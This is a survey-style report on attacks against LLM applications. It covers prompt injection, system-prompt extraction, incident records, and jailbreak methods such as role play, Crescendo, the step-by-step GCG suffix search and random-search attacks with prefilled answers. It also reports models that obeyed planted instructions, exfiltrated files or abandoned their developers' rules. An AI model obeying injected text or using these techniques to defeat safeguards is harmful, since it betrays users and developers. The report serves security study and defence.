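# Attacks on applications built with large language models, and the defences proposed in 2024

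## How an LLM application works and where it can be attacked

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a large body of text how to continue any text it receives. An LLM application combines such a model with instructions, data sources and ordinary software to do tasks such as answering a company's customers, summarising mail or writing code. If the application also chooses and carries out actions through software tools, often many in a row, developers call it an agent.

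People attack LLM applications mainly by writing text that the model will process. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) popularised the name "prompt injection" for text that makes an application follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's. His first example came from Riley Goodside, who had asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's main commercial model, to translate a sentence that contained an order to ignore the translation task. GPT-3 replied with a taunt. In August 2026 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks software risks, put prompt injection first on its list for LLM applications for the third year running, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). The number of recorded incidents is still fairly low, as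 the headline suggests.

### One request through an office assistant

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant with three tools. One searches the employee's mail, one searches the company's shared files, and one sends messages. An employee, Maria, asks the assistant to find the printing firm's latest mail about the brochures, check the delivery date against the project plan, and tell her colleague Tom whether it fits.

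Before Maria's message reaches the model, the application code builds a longer text around it. This text starts with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. Here, they describe the assistant's job, list the tools and the format for calling them, and forbid sending files outside the company. The code then adds the earlier conversation, because the model has no memory of its own between calls, followed by Maria's new message.

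The application may also add documents to the prompt before the model responds. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), code searches a document store for passages that resemble the question and pastes them into the prompt. For Maria, the search finds two pages of the project plan. Willison (2025) explains in *Prompt injection*, his series of posts, that a similarity search always returns its nearest match, however poor, whereas a keyword search can return nothing. A developer had built a test chatbot on the documentation of one of Willison's programs. Although nobody was attacking it, the chatbot answered a question about the meaning of life in the voice of a gerbil, because the nearest passage in the documentation was a sample prompt about pretending to be one.

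The model then computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats the process until the output is complete. For Maria's request, the model first outputs a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the mail search and the search terms. The model has no connection to the mail server, so application code reads the tool call, runs the search with Maria's permissions and adds the result, the full text of the printing firm's mail, to the model's input for another run. The model next outputs a call that sends Tom a message. After one more run, it produces an answer for Maria, which the front end displays with formatting, live links and sometimes images. Attackers have used this display feature to carry data out.

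In *Practical LLM Security*, a talk drawn from his work as a security architect at Nvidia, Harang (2024) compared the control flow of such systems. A plain chatbot makes one pass per message. A RAG system makes two, one to look up passages and one to answer, in an order the developer fixes in advance. When a system uses tools, the model's output determines which tool runs next, with what parameters, and when to stop. Text that influences the output can therefore redirect the whole procedure, and in Maria's case the text includes an email from another company.

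### One sequence of tokens

The context window is all the text the model reads at once, whatever its source. By the last pass, it contains text from the assistant's developer, Maria, whoever wrote the project plan, and the printing firm. Willison explained in 2023 that all this text becomes a single sequence of integers, one for each token, and that the model generates a statistically plausible continuation of it.

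Applications wrap each stretch of text in role tags, which label it as system prompt, user message, model output or tool output, and providers train their models to give some roles priority over others. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that system prompts are meant to outrank user messages, and that the model should use tool output as information but never follow instructions in it. But the tags are themselves tokens in the sequence, and no mechanism outside the model enforces them, so their effect depends on the model's training.

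To test this, Ye and his co-authors trained classifiers to read from a model's internal activations which role a token appeared to have. The training data consisted of identical passages in different tags, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then wrapped an entire short conversation about gardening, including the model's own reasoning, in user tags. In gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the reasoning passages still registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85%, and as user text with 2%, so the style of the writing had outweighed the tags. Tests on other models pointed the same way. If this holds generally, an outsider can gain the user's authority by writing the way users write.

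### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison chose the name "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to a database. A vulnerable website builds its command by inserting what a visitor typed, such as a username, directly into a prepared string. If the visitor types a quotation mark followed by a command, the quotation mark ends the username early and the database runs the visitor's command. According to the US standards institute NIST (2025), a similar flaw underlies many LLM vulnerabilities, because data and instructions do not reach the model through separate channels.

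Prompt injection has the same cause as SQL injection, but the fix for SQL injection doesn't carry over. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command with a blank in it and the username separately, so the database never interprets the username as a command. In 2022 Willison hoped for a similar separation in language models, with one field for instructions and another for data. One of OpenAI's models already had two such fields, and injections through the data field still worked. In April 2023 he added a note that the idea looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on current architectures.

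In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C called comparing the two attacks dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect a complete fix. A database engine processes commands and stored values differently, so engineers can enforce the distinction. An LLM has no such distinction and only predicts the next token. He prefers to treat the model as a "confused deputy", a component that a less privileged party tricks into using its privileges on that party's behalf. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers an LLM "inherently confusable". He therefore argues that designers should limit what a successful attack can do, and should not use an LLM where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

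A further difficulty is that users of an LLM assistant can legitimately turn data into instructions, whereas in SQL the programmer decides in advance which part is the command. If Maria tells the assistant to do whatever Tom asks in his last email, Tom's email becomes a legitimate source of instructions. Even a perfectly accurate label identifying the text as email would not determine which of its requests the assistant should carry out.

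### Who can write into the context window

| Party | What it can write | What authority the text should carry |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | System prompt, descriptions of tools | Sets the rules |
| User (Maria) | Typed requests, uploaded files | Directs the work within those rules |
| Third party (the printing firm, a colleague, the owner of a web page) | Mail, shared documents, web pages, data that tools return | None, unless the user grants it |

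In direct prompt injection, the user types the attack. Maria might try to persuade the assistant to break its rule against sending files outside the company, and the developer or the employer would be the victim. In indirect prompt injection, the attack is in content that the application reads, and the victim is often the user, who may see nothing unusual. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV instructing the recruiter's screening system to approve it. The applicant can do this without an account on that system.

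Third parties are the hardest to defend against because there are so many of them. Harang counts anyone who can get content into the prompt as a potential attacker, and each new data source enlarges that group. Anyone who knows Maria's address can write into her assistant's context window. The shared files are safer only if outsiders cannot add to them, and Harang describes a case in which an attacker silently shared a malicious document with the victim so that the assistant's search would find it.

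### The model, the application and the platform

A request like Maria's passes through a model, an application and a platform. Each can be attacked, and different companies often run them. The model is the trained network, including any refusal behaviour its provider trained into it. The application is the system prompt, retrieval, tools, permissions and front end around the model. The platform is the service on which many users, and often outside developers, run models or applications. It includes accounts, stored files and shared computing resources.

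Early research concentrated on the model. In *A New Era in LLM Security*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that this misses much of the danger. They divided OpenAI's GPT-4 product into objects (the model, the front end, web tools, plugins, and a sandbox for running code) and examined both what each object does and what passes between objects. For each, they asked whether any constraint existed and whether an attacker could get round it. The second question matters more than in ordinary software because a rule that works through a model's output works only with some probability. For instance, they got past both a rule that discouraged the model from producing certain image links and a separate check on links before they were displayed.

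A flaw at one level may be impossible to repair at another. Wu's team also found that files a user had uploaded in one session could be accessed from another. Training the model could not fix this, because the fault lay in how the service separated its sessions. Such services were already numerous by November 2023, when a third-party store listed more than 20,000 customised versions of ChatGPT, according to Wu and colleagues.

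An LLM application also inherits the weaknesses of its databases, interfaces and libraries, as Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) stress in *LLM in the Middle*, a systematic review of threats and defences. Harang and his colleagues had seen deployed systems with plugins that ran model-written code without isolating it, plugins open to classic SQL injection, and confidential documents with the wrong permissions. He advises treating everything the model outputs as if an attacker had written it. In Maria's assistant, the code that sends messages should check recipients as strictly as if the request had come from the open internet.

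### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give answers it was trained to withhold, such as directions for making a weapon. Writers disagree about how jailbreaking relates to prompt injection. The security vendor Pillar Security points out that OWASP's 2025 list and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, both class jailbreaking as a form of injection. NIST places jailbreaks among "direct prompting attacks", its broader term for attacks by a system's main user. Li and Fung argue in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* that the two do not belong in one list, because injection is a technique and jailbreaking is an objective.

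Willison distinguishes prompt injection, which requires an application to combine trusted and untrusted text, from jailbreaking, which targets the model's safety training. Schulhoff writes in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking* (2024) that he regarded jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection until a conversation on X changed his mind. Harang does not count jailbreaking as a security issue, "unless you really squint hard".

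Following Willison, this report uses "jailbreak" for an input that defeats the model's refusals and "prompt injection" for one that displaces the instructions of the developer or user. One input can do both, for example when a user overrides safety rules that the developer put in the system prompt. The distinction matters for filtering. A filter trained on jailbreaks looks for harmful requests, such as those about napalm. It can miss an email that asks the assistant to forward the latest sales figures to an outside address, because the same request would be legitimate if the user had written it.

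### How researchers measure attacks

Sending those figures to the outsider would be exfiltration, the movement of private data out of a system to an attacker. Ye and colleagues tested this on a computer that held a file of secrets. They asked an agent to summarise a web page in which they had hidden a fake user command to upload the file. They ran 100 attacks and counted one as successful when the agent sent the file to a remote server. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, was between 0 and 2% for every model except gpt-oss-20b, at 26%. When the researchers added invented reasoning in the model's own style to the same command, the rate rose to between 56 and 70% for all the models.

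An attack success rate measures how often one particular attack works against a model, so a low rate is weak evidence about how the model will handle a different attack. The rate is also per attempt. If each malicious email has a 1% chance of working and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 300 of them has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^300).

Results also depend on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker can inspect the model's internals and use them to calculate which changes to a text will work best, while a black-box attacker sees only the answers. A grey-box attacker has partial information, such as the probabilities of individual tokens. NIST notes that attacks developed on a published model sometimes transfer to a closed one, so keeping a model's internals secret offers limited protection. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge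 of the defence it has to beat, which makes it a much harder test than replaying old attack texts.

An assistant that refuses to open mail can bring any of these rates to zero, so researchers also measure utility, which is how well a defended system still does its ordinary work. For Maria, that work includes reading what the printing firm sent.

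## What the records of incidents show

Attack success rates come from tests that researchers set up themselves. People use incident records to learn how often attacks happen outside such tests. These records mix four kinds of report. Some describe harm to a real victim, such as a company that lost files to an attacker. Others describe malicious instructions that somebody planted in a web page or an email, though it may be unclear whether any application obeyed them. In a vulnerability disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw and the developer repairs it, often with no sign that an attacker ever used it. In a laboratory demonstration, researchers attack their own system or one they have permission to attack.

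News coverage can blur these differences. In August 2026 the email security company Barracuda demonstrated how an intruder could exploit an AI email assistant. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reported the demonstration under a headline about an "AI-powered" attack. Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026) describes a scenario in which intruders who have already taken over an employee's account ask Microsoft's Copilot who is who in the inbox, then have it draft an email to the chief executive in the employee's style. This was a proof of concept, so it is not evidence that criminals do the same, or of how often they might.

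### OWASP's list and the missing incidents

OWASP used to rank the risks of LLM applications only by asking practitioners. For the August 2026 edition, it also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI, as its co-chair Steve Wilson told the security vendor ReversingLabs. Of these records, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail for classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to assign them to a type of risk.

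The practitioners' vote supplied three-quarters of the final score and the incident data one quarter. The project leaders argued that a single noisy year of data should not override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. They considered a quarter enough to move an entry by a tier where the vote and the data were far apart. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account that quotes the document at length, describes where they agreed and where they didn't:

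| Risk | Practitioners' vote | Incident data | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | First | Outside the top ten | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | High | High | 2 |
| Excessive agency (more tools, permissions or autonomy than the task needs) | High | High | 3 |
| Misinformation | Near the bottom | Near the top | 7 |

Prompt injection therefore ranks first because of the vote. OWASP attributes the small number of recorded cases to a "defense effect", meaning that security teams work hard to stop injections, so few clear cases reach a public database. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP concludes the public count understates the risk.

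This may be right, but the low count alone cannot confirm it. The count would also be low if attackers seldom tried, if attacks succeeded without anyone noticing, or if databases filed them under other names. An independent check is also desirable because the sponsors that OWASP (2026) announced in September include WitnessAI and Evoke Security, which sell protection for AI systems. Practitioners see attacks that never become public, so their worries are still evidence, but a vote cannot show which of the four explanations is correct.

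### What software advisories record

Reading the records closely should turn up incidents filed under other names. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) collected 295 security advisories from GitHub, a large host of open-source software. The advisories, which developers use to warn users about flaws in a software package, mentioned LLM-related terms and dated from January 2025 to January 2026.

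Most of the flaws were conventional, so much of the repair work is familiar to any web developer. Advisories carry labels from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. The most frequent label was code injection, with 24 advisories. Command injection and unsafe deserialisation, in which a program loads stored data in a way that can let an attacker run code, had 22 each. The researchers found no new class of code-level weakness specific to LLM software, although labels from a fixed catalogue leave limited room to find one.

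The team then drew 100 advisories at random from the 260 that affected packages with an actual or plausible role in LLM systems. Two annotators labelled each advisory by hand with OWASP's 2025 categories and could assign more than one. They assigned the supply chain category (flaws in third-party models, tools and other components) to 44 advisories, excessive agency to 20 and prompt injection to 18.

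Prompt injection ranked third in this sample but would have missed the top ten on OWASP's incident data. The difference is probably partly because OWASP included a database of AI harms, where false answers are likely to be common, whereas none of the 100 advisories concerned misinformation. Labelling could also matter. The overlaps that Shifat and colleagues report imply that 13 of the 18 prompt injection advisories were also labelled as excessive agency or improper output handling (using a model's output without checking it).

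In one of these cases, an attacker's text could influence the arguments of a tool call, and the application passed those arguments unchecked to an interface that executed commands. Someone who looks only at the programming error will call this command injection. GitHub's advisories have no field for whether a model was involved. If OWASP's classifiers had to choose one heading for each record, they may have classified some prompt injections by their consequences.

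The GitHub study does not show how often attackers use these flaws, because it covers disclosures, not attacks. About a fifth of the advisories had no fix when the researchers collected them, so some of the flaws may have remained usable for a while.

### Counting injections in the wild

Researchers can also count the instructions that people have planted in web pages, including those that an application's defences would block. If incidents are few because security teams block constant attempts, researchers should find many planted instructions.

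Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) made the most careful count of prompt injections on web pages, in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections. The search covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly a website). More than half of the 27,860 matches were something else, such as tutorials or news about prompt injection. After review, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about eight pages in a million and one host in 87,000.

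The sites' own operators had written 81% of these instructions, often to interfere with programs that copy their content. Khodayari and colleagues added instructions found through two search services for internet-connected machines, which brought the total to 15,387, and sorted them all by purpose. More than half were meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce junk such as random numbers. Thousands more were meant to forbid the reuse of personal or copyrighted material, or to expose bots by asking any AI reader to include a certain word in its reply. Only 13 were meant to extract information, and nine of those targeted only the system prompt.

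Google surveyed several editions of the same archive and published its results in April 2026. It too found many pranks, attempts to win recommendations for a business, and efforts to keep AI agents away. The few injections aimed at stealing data or deleting files were crude, and most looked like experiments by individual site owners. Google also reported that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

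That figure is hard to interpret because Google published no absolute numbers with it. A rise from 25 cases to 33 and a rise from 2,500 to 3,300 are both 32%. The archive's monthly editions also vary between two and three billion pages, so unless Google adjusted for size, a larger edition could account for some of the increase. Google treats the rise as a sign of growing interest and expects larger and more sophisticated attacks, but its evidence supports the first claim better than the second.

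Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found more deliberate attempts in its own monitoring data. Its March 2026 report examines one scam page in detail and lists twelve other cases. The scam page advertised "military glasses" and contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. Other pages contained instructions for agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account, buy running shoes or delete a database.

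Unit 42 rated severity by the attacker's apparent intent. A single hidden line asking an assistant to delete a database therefore counts as critical, though it would have no effect on an assistant without database access. In discussing the scam page, the team wrote that it knew of no confirmed case where such an attack had succeeded against an ad-checking system in actual use. The report gives percentages for each type of intent but not the number of pages they are based on, so it shows that criminals have begun to try these attacks but not how many have.

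None of these web surveys covers private mail, where an attacker can choose the victim. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises a phishing campaign that Barracuda described in October 2026. The sample email came from a public-sector domain, and its sender and recipient addresses were identical, so it resembled internal mail. It had a password-protected attachment, which mail filters have trouble inspecting, and gave the password in the message. It also contained hidden instructions that could make the recipient's AI assistant present the message as genuine or urgent, so a recipient who had skipped the email might open it after asking the assistant for an inbox summary.

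Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. Its earlier *Threat Spotlight* (2025) had also described malicious prompts in harmless-looking emails. The two reports, both from one vendor, establish that attackers use the method in email but do not show how often.

### Blocked, rare or unnoticed?

The rarity of attacks on the open web explains much of the shortage of recorded thefts there. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on very few sites, and almost none were meant to steal data. Their search could miss disguised wording, text in other languages and pages that show an injection only to AI visitors, so the true number is higher, but it would have to be far higher for data theft through web pages to look common.

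The same researchers also tested whether the injections worked. They asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 different injections, giving each model every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. They checked every answer by hand. Closed commercial models followed the planted instruction in 5 of 800 trials, or 0.6%. Small open models followed it in 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text, which removes the markup that shows where text was hidden.

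This supports part of OWASP's explanation, because most attempts do fail. But the models were tested without filters or other protection, so crude injections mostly fail against good models even without a security team's work. The result is also weak evidence about skilled attackers. Ye and colleagues succeeded far more often against agents by using invented reasoning, and an attacker who had studied their method would not plant the kind of text that dominates Common Crawl.

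Attacks could also go unnoticed. About 87% of the injections that Khodayari's team found were invisible to human readers. The closed models mentioned the injection in only a quarter of trials, and in roughly 70% they did not obey it, mention it or fail. A company that relied on its assistant's answers to detect attacks would miss most of those that failed. In six trials, a model recognised the malicious instruction and carried it out anyway.

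Successful attacks may also go unrecognised. An employee who reads a slightly distorted summary has no reason to report it, and if she then opens a malicious attachment, investigators may record the incident as ordinary phishing. Public data do not show how often this happens.

OWASP's "defense effect" is plausible for companies with strong security teams, but the public evidence for it is thin. Better evidence would be counts of blocked attempts from those companies' logs, along with the number of messages and pages their assistants had read. Until companies publish such figures, it seems safer to treat the first place on OWASP's list as expert judgement about possible failures rather than a measurement of the most common ones.

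### Frequency and damage

Calculating how often attacks occur requires a denominator. For Maria's assistant, the useful figures would be the share of incoming emails that contain an injection and the share of those injections that succeed. The web surveys come closest to the first figure, but they cover archived pages, and an agent doesn't visit pages at random. A vulnerability database has no comparable denominator. Its entries increase when developers release more software or when more researchers look for flaws, even if attackers do nothing new.

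The records are also weak evidence of trends. Khodayari and colleagues looked for year-old copies of the pages that contained injections in October 2025. Of the pages for which they found a copy, 66% had already contained an injection a year earlier. Much of the material was therefore older than the 2026 reports that drew attention to it. The 66% figure cannot be used to calculate growth, because the researchers checked only pages that still had an injection and so missed any injections that had disappeared in the meantime. Turnover may be considerable. In January 2026 the researchers revisited the 4,608 injections that were in HTML elements, most of them hidden from human readers, and found that about a third were gone or no longer shown to the researchers.

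Damage is even harder to infer, because a count weights every case equally. The most common template in the web study, a request for random numbers, appeared 3,504 times and would at worst spoil a summary. The 13 attempts to extract information mostly targeted customer-support agents, which may have access to customer records and payment systems. One successful attempt could do more damage than all the junk requests combined. Similarly, a flaw in a GitHub package counts as one advisory whether ten companies or ten thousand run the package.

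Visible failures are also more likely to enter public records. This may be one reason why misinformation ranked so much higher in OWASP's incident data than in the vote. Users can often recognise a wrong answer and publish it, but the theft of a file can go unnoticed because the original stays in place. Estimating the losses from prompt injection would require reports that trace planted text through the model's context to a particular action and loss. Attacked companies hold most of the necessary logs and have little incentive to publish them.

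## Attacks typed by the user

Two of the best-known direct prompt injections began with people playing with a company's chatbot. In December 2023 Chris White, a software engineer, noticed that the chat window on a Chevrolet dealer's website in Watsonville, California, was "powered by ChatGPT". He asked it for a Python script, and it wrote one. His screenshots spread and others joined in. One user got the chatbot to agree to sell a 2024 Tahoe for one dollar and to call this "a legally binding offer", according to the AI Incident Database's *Chevrolet of Watsonville*.

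Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) points out that the offer was not binding. Fullpath, which supplied the chatbot, shut it down on the dealer's site. Fullpath's chief executive told Business Insider that the chatbot had disclosed no confidential dealership data. In his own account, *What Really Happened When Fullpath’s ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral*, Horwitz (2023) counted 3,000 attempts to make it say silly things and said 99% of them failed. These figures come from the supplier, but Business Insider read some of the logs and confirmed that the chatbot often refused. A 1% success rate would still mean about 30 successes, and a handful of screenshots was enough to make the news.

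The delivery company DPD had a similar experience in January 2024. Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, was looking for a parcel, and the company's chatbot could neither help nor connect him with a person. He asked it for a joke, then a poem about its own failings, and then some swearing. The chatbot said it was not allowed to swear, but later did so and called DPD the worst delivery firm in the world. DPD blamed an error after a system update and disabled the AI element, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) in *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings*. The chatbot seemed to be back within days.

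In both cases a user's text overrode the developer's instructions, and the company suffered a short outage and some ridicule. The damage was small largely because the chatbots could do little except produce text. If the dealer's chatbot had been able to issue sales contracts, the same conversation might have led to a real dispute.

Nobody attacked Air Canada's chatbot, though writers often list it alongside these cases; the University of Sydney (2026), for example, groups it with DPD's. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. A page linked in the same answer ruled out claims after travel. In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline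 to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, so the case is not evidence about LLMs in particular.

Air Canada is the only one of the three companies known to have paid a customer. It needed a chatbot whose answers matched its policy page, and protection against prompt injection would not have helped. Moffatt won because relying on the chatbot was reasonable, which would be hard to argue for a customer who had talked a chatbot into selling a car for one dollar.

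### Extracting the system prompt

Users can also try to make an application reveal its system prompt. Many developers treat the prompt as a trade secret because it may be the main difference between their product and the model it runs on.

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, measured how often a user can extract an application's secret prompt. They wrote five requests for the text of the conversation and had GPT-4 paraphrase them into 100 more. A model may invent a plausible prompt, but it is less likely to invent the same one in response to different requests, so they trained a second model to compare the replies. They counted an extraction as successful when the guess contained at least 90% of the prompt's tokens in the right order. Average success rates on 11 models ranged from 68% to 95%, with GPT-4 at 86%. A full attack on GPT-4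 cost less than a dollar per prompt.

The same researchers tested a filter that returned an empty answer whenever the output shared a run of five words with the prompt. This reduced the original attack's success rate to zero on the three models they tried, including GPT-4. They then asked for the prompt in a disguised form that they could convert back. The filter still stopped almost everything on Alpaca-7B, a small model, but the researchers recovered between 68% and 80% of the prompts from Llama-2-chat-70B, because the larger model was better at following the instructions for the disguise.

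An attacker may be able to recover a system prompt without making the model repeat it. *PromptKeeper* (2024) describes an attack that collects 64 answers to a set of four questions and passes them to a small second model trained to infer system prompts from such answers.

*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also automates the choice of tactics. It gives a coding agent 28 tactics, half of them single messages and half conversations of several turns. The agent favours tactics that have worked on the current target, but gives a bonus to those it has seldom tried. It had 20 attempts per model and succeeded on all 41 commercial models tested.

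That result is uncertain because success meant that repeated attempts and different tactics produced similar text, so a model that consistently invented the same prompt would also pass. The researchers compared one result, a prompt from Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, with a copy recovered from the program's files, and the two were very close in meaning. But about a quarter of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, which suggests that some of the text they produced was not a real system prompt.

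Their test of defences is more reliable because they knew the true prompts. On four leading models, an instruction not to reveal the prompt reduced the quality of the extracted text by only 6.0%. Adding a description of the common attacks to the prompt reduced it by 18.4%.

Developers should therefore write system prompts on the assumption that users will read them. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises against putting passwords or access keys in the prompt and against using it as a security control. It gives the example of a banking chatbot whose prompt contains a daily transaction limit of $5,000. If the limit exists only in the prompt, the bank is relying on the model to enforce it, which is a weakness even if nobody ever sees the prompt.

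A leaked prompt can still help an attacker. As Zheng and colleagues point out, someone who learns that a model gives fuller answers in an educational context can write a request that appears educational. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, OWASP renamed the category "hidden context exposure" in its 2026 list so that it covers anything in the context window that users are not supposed to see. The training company SecureFlag includes tool descriptions and retrieved documents in this category.

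### Jailbreaks through role play and persuasion

In 2023 Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt gave two reasons why refusal training fails, and researchers still use them to classify jailbreaks. The first, competing objectives, is that providers train a model both to help and to refuse, so an attacker can write a request in which the pull towards helping is stronger. The second, mismatched generalisation, is that the model can handle kinds of text that its refusal training did not cover.

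Role play is the most familiar type. The user asks for forbidden material as part of a fiction, such as the lines of a character who has no rules. Zheng's team classifies role play as mismatched generalisation, since the fiction makes the request look different from those the model learned to refuse. Role play arguably involves competing objectives too, because staying in character is a way of being helpful.

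Other jailbreaks spread the request over a conversation. In Crescendo, a method that Russinovich and colleagues published in 2024, the user starts with an innocent question and moves towards the goal in small steps. Other methods split a forbidden question into harmless parts, or get the model to agree to a small request before making a larger one. A filter that checks one message at a time may miss these attacks because each message can look harmless by itself.

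Persuasion can also work in a single message. Zeng and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 to reword harmful requests persuasively, and reached a 92% success rate against Llama-2-Chat-7B, an open model from Meta. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025) note in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* that this rate was measured with ten tries per request. With one try, the rate was 46%.

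### Automated search: greedy coordinate gradient

Writing jailbreaks by hand takes ingenuity, and a provider can train its next model to resist the ones that circulate. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) automated the work with a search algorithm called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and appends a 20-token suffix, which usually ends up looking like gibberish. The algorithm is white-box, meaning that it needs access to the internals of the model it runs on.

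The search needs a number that measures how close a suffix is to working. Zou's team chose a target reply, the opening words of an answer that agrees to the request and restates it. Let x be the whole input, including the suffix, and let y₁ to y_H be the tokens of the target reply. The loss is the negative log-probability of that reply:

L(x) = −log p(y₁, …, y_H | x) = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_H | x, y₁, …, y_H₋₁)]

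The loss is about 6.9 when the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving the target reply, and about 0.7 when the chance is one half. The target covers only the opening because a model that has begun to comply tends to continue, and because the attacker does not know in advance what the full answer would look like. One agreeing word would be too weak a target, since a suffix could produce it by changing the subject to something harmless.

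Lowering the loss is difficult because tokens are discrete. A program can adjust the brightness of a pixel slightly, but it has to replace a token entirely. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix allows about 640,000 single replacements, and testing each would take a separate run of the model. GCG narrows them down as follows:

1. The program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the choice of token at each position. This gives a rough estimate, for every token in the vocabulary, of how much the loss would change if that token went there.
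2. For each position, it keeps the 256 tokens with the most promising estimates, which leaves 5,120 possible swaps.
3. It picks 512 of these swaps at random and runs the model on each to compute the actual loss.
4. It adopts the swap with the lowest loss and returns to the first step. Zou's team ran 500 rounds.

The third step is necessary because a gradient describes very small changes, and swapping a token is a large one. An older method, AutoPrompt, works in nearly the same way but is much less effective because it picks one position in advance and tests swaps only there. In a search for one suffix that would work on 25 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, AutoPrompt's suffix succeeded on 36% of them and GCG's on 88%. GCG's suffix also worked on 84% of 100 requests not used in the search.

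To find such a universal suffix, the program adds up the losses for several requests. It starts with one request and adds the next only once the suffix works on those before it. The sum can also include losses from several models. Suffixes that the researchers computed this way on open models also worked on commercial models whose internals they could not see.

| Model | Request alone | Best result with one optimised suffix | At least one of several suffixes works |
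|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| PaLM-2 (Google) | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

People usually quote the figures in the last column, which allow the attacker several tries. Zou and colleagues suggested that the attack transferred well to OpenAI's models because Vicuna, one of the open models used in the search, was trained on ChatGPT's answers. They also found that a long search could make a suffix worse at attacking other models, because the suffix became too specific to the models used in the search.

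### Random search and the 100% result

In a paper first posted in April 2024, Andriushchenko and colleagues showed that an attack can work without gradients. They combined a handwritten template, which pushes the model to begin its answer in a set way, with a suffix of 25 tokens. Their program changes a few neighbouring tokens at a random place in the suffix. It keeps the change if this raises the log-probability that the answer begins with a word such as "Sure", and discards it otherwise. The program tries up to 10,000 such changes and can restart up to ten times.

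Random search for a suffix to add to the prompt needs only the probabilities of output tokens, which some commercial interfaces supplied. On Llama-2-Chat-7B, the prompt template alone never worked, and adding random search raised the success rate to 50%. The rate reached 100% when the search for a difficult request started from a suffix that had worked on an easier one. Anthropic's interface did not provide token probabilities for its Claude models, but it let users write the beginning of the model's answer, so the researchers wrote one that agreed to the request.

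The researchers reported 100% success on GPT-4o, several versions of Llama and Claude, and many other models. They tested 50 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful if GPT-4, as judge, gave the answer the top score of ten. When they read the answers themselves, they found that around 20% of the judge's positive verdicts on Claude 2.1 were wrong, compared with fewer than 5% on other models. A top score also does not show that an answer's instructions would work in practice.

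R2D2's developers had trained the model specifically to withstand GCG, but the researchers bypassed that training with a different template that included an example of a harmful answer. They adapted their method to each model, and no single version worked on all of them.

### What testers report in 2026

Current models are much harder to jailbreak than earlier ones. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested both models with four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests, and three judge models voted on every apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks. Fixed ways of obscuring a request almost never worked. Most successes came from automated searches that revised their prompts as they went.

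The security vendor 0DIN keeps a catalogue of known jailbreaks and counts how many work on each new model. It found 130 that worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, although testing of Fable 5 ended early. This suggests that Anthropic is fixing known vulnerabilities, but the counts are weaker evidence about new attacks, for the reason that R2D2 illustrates.

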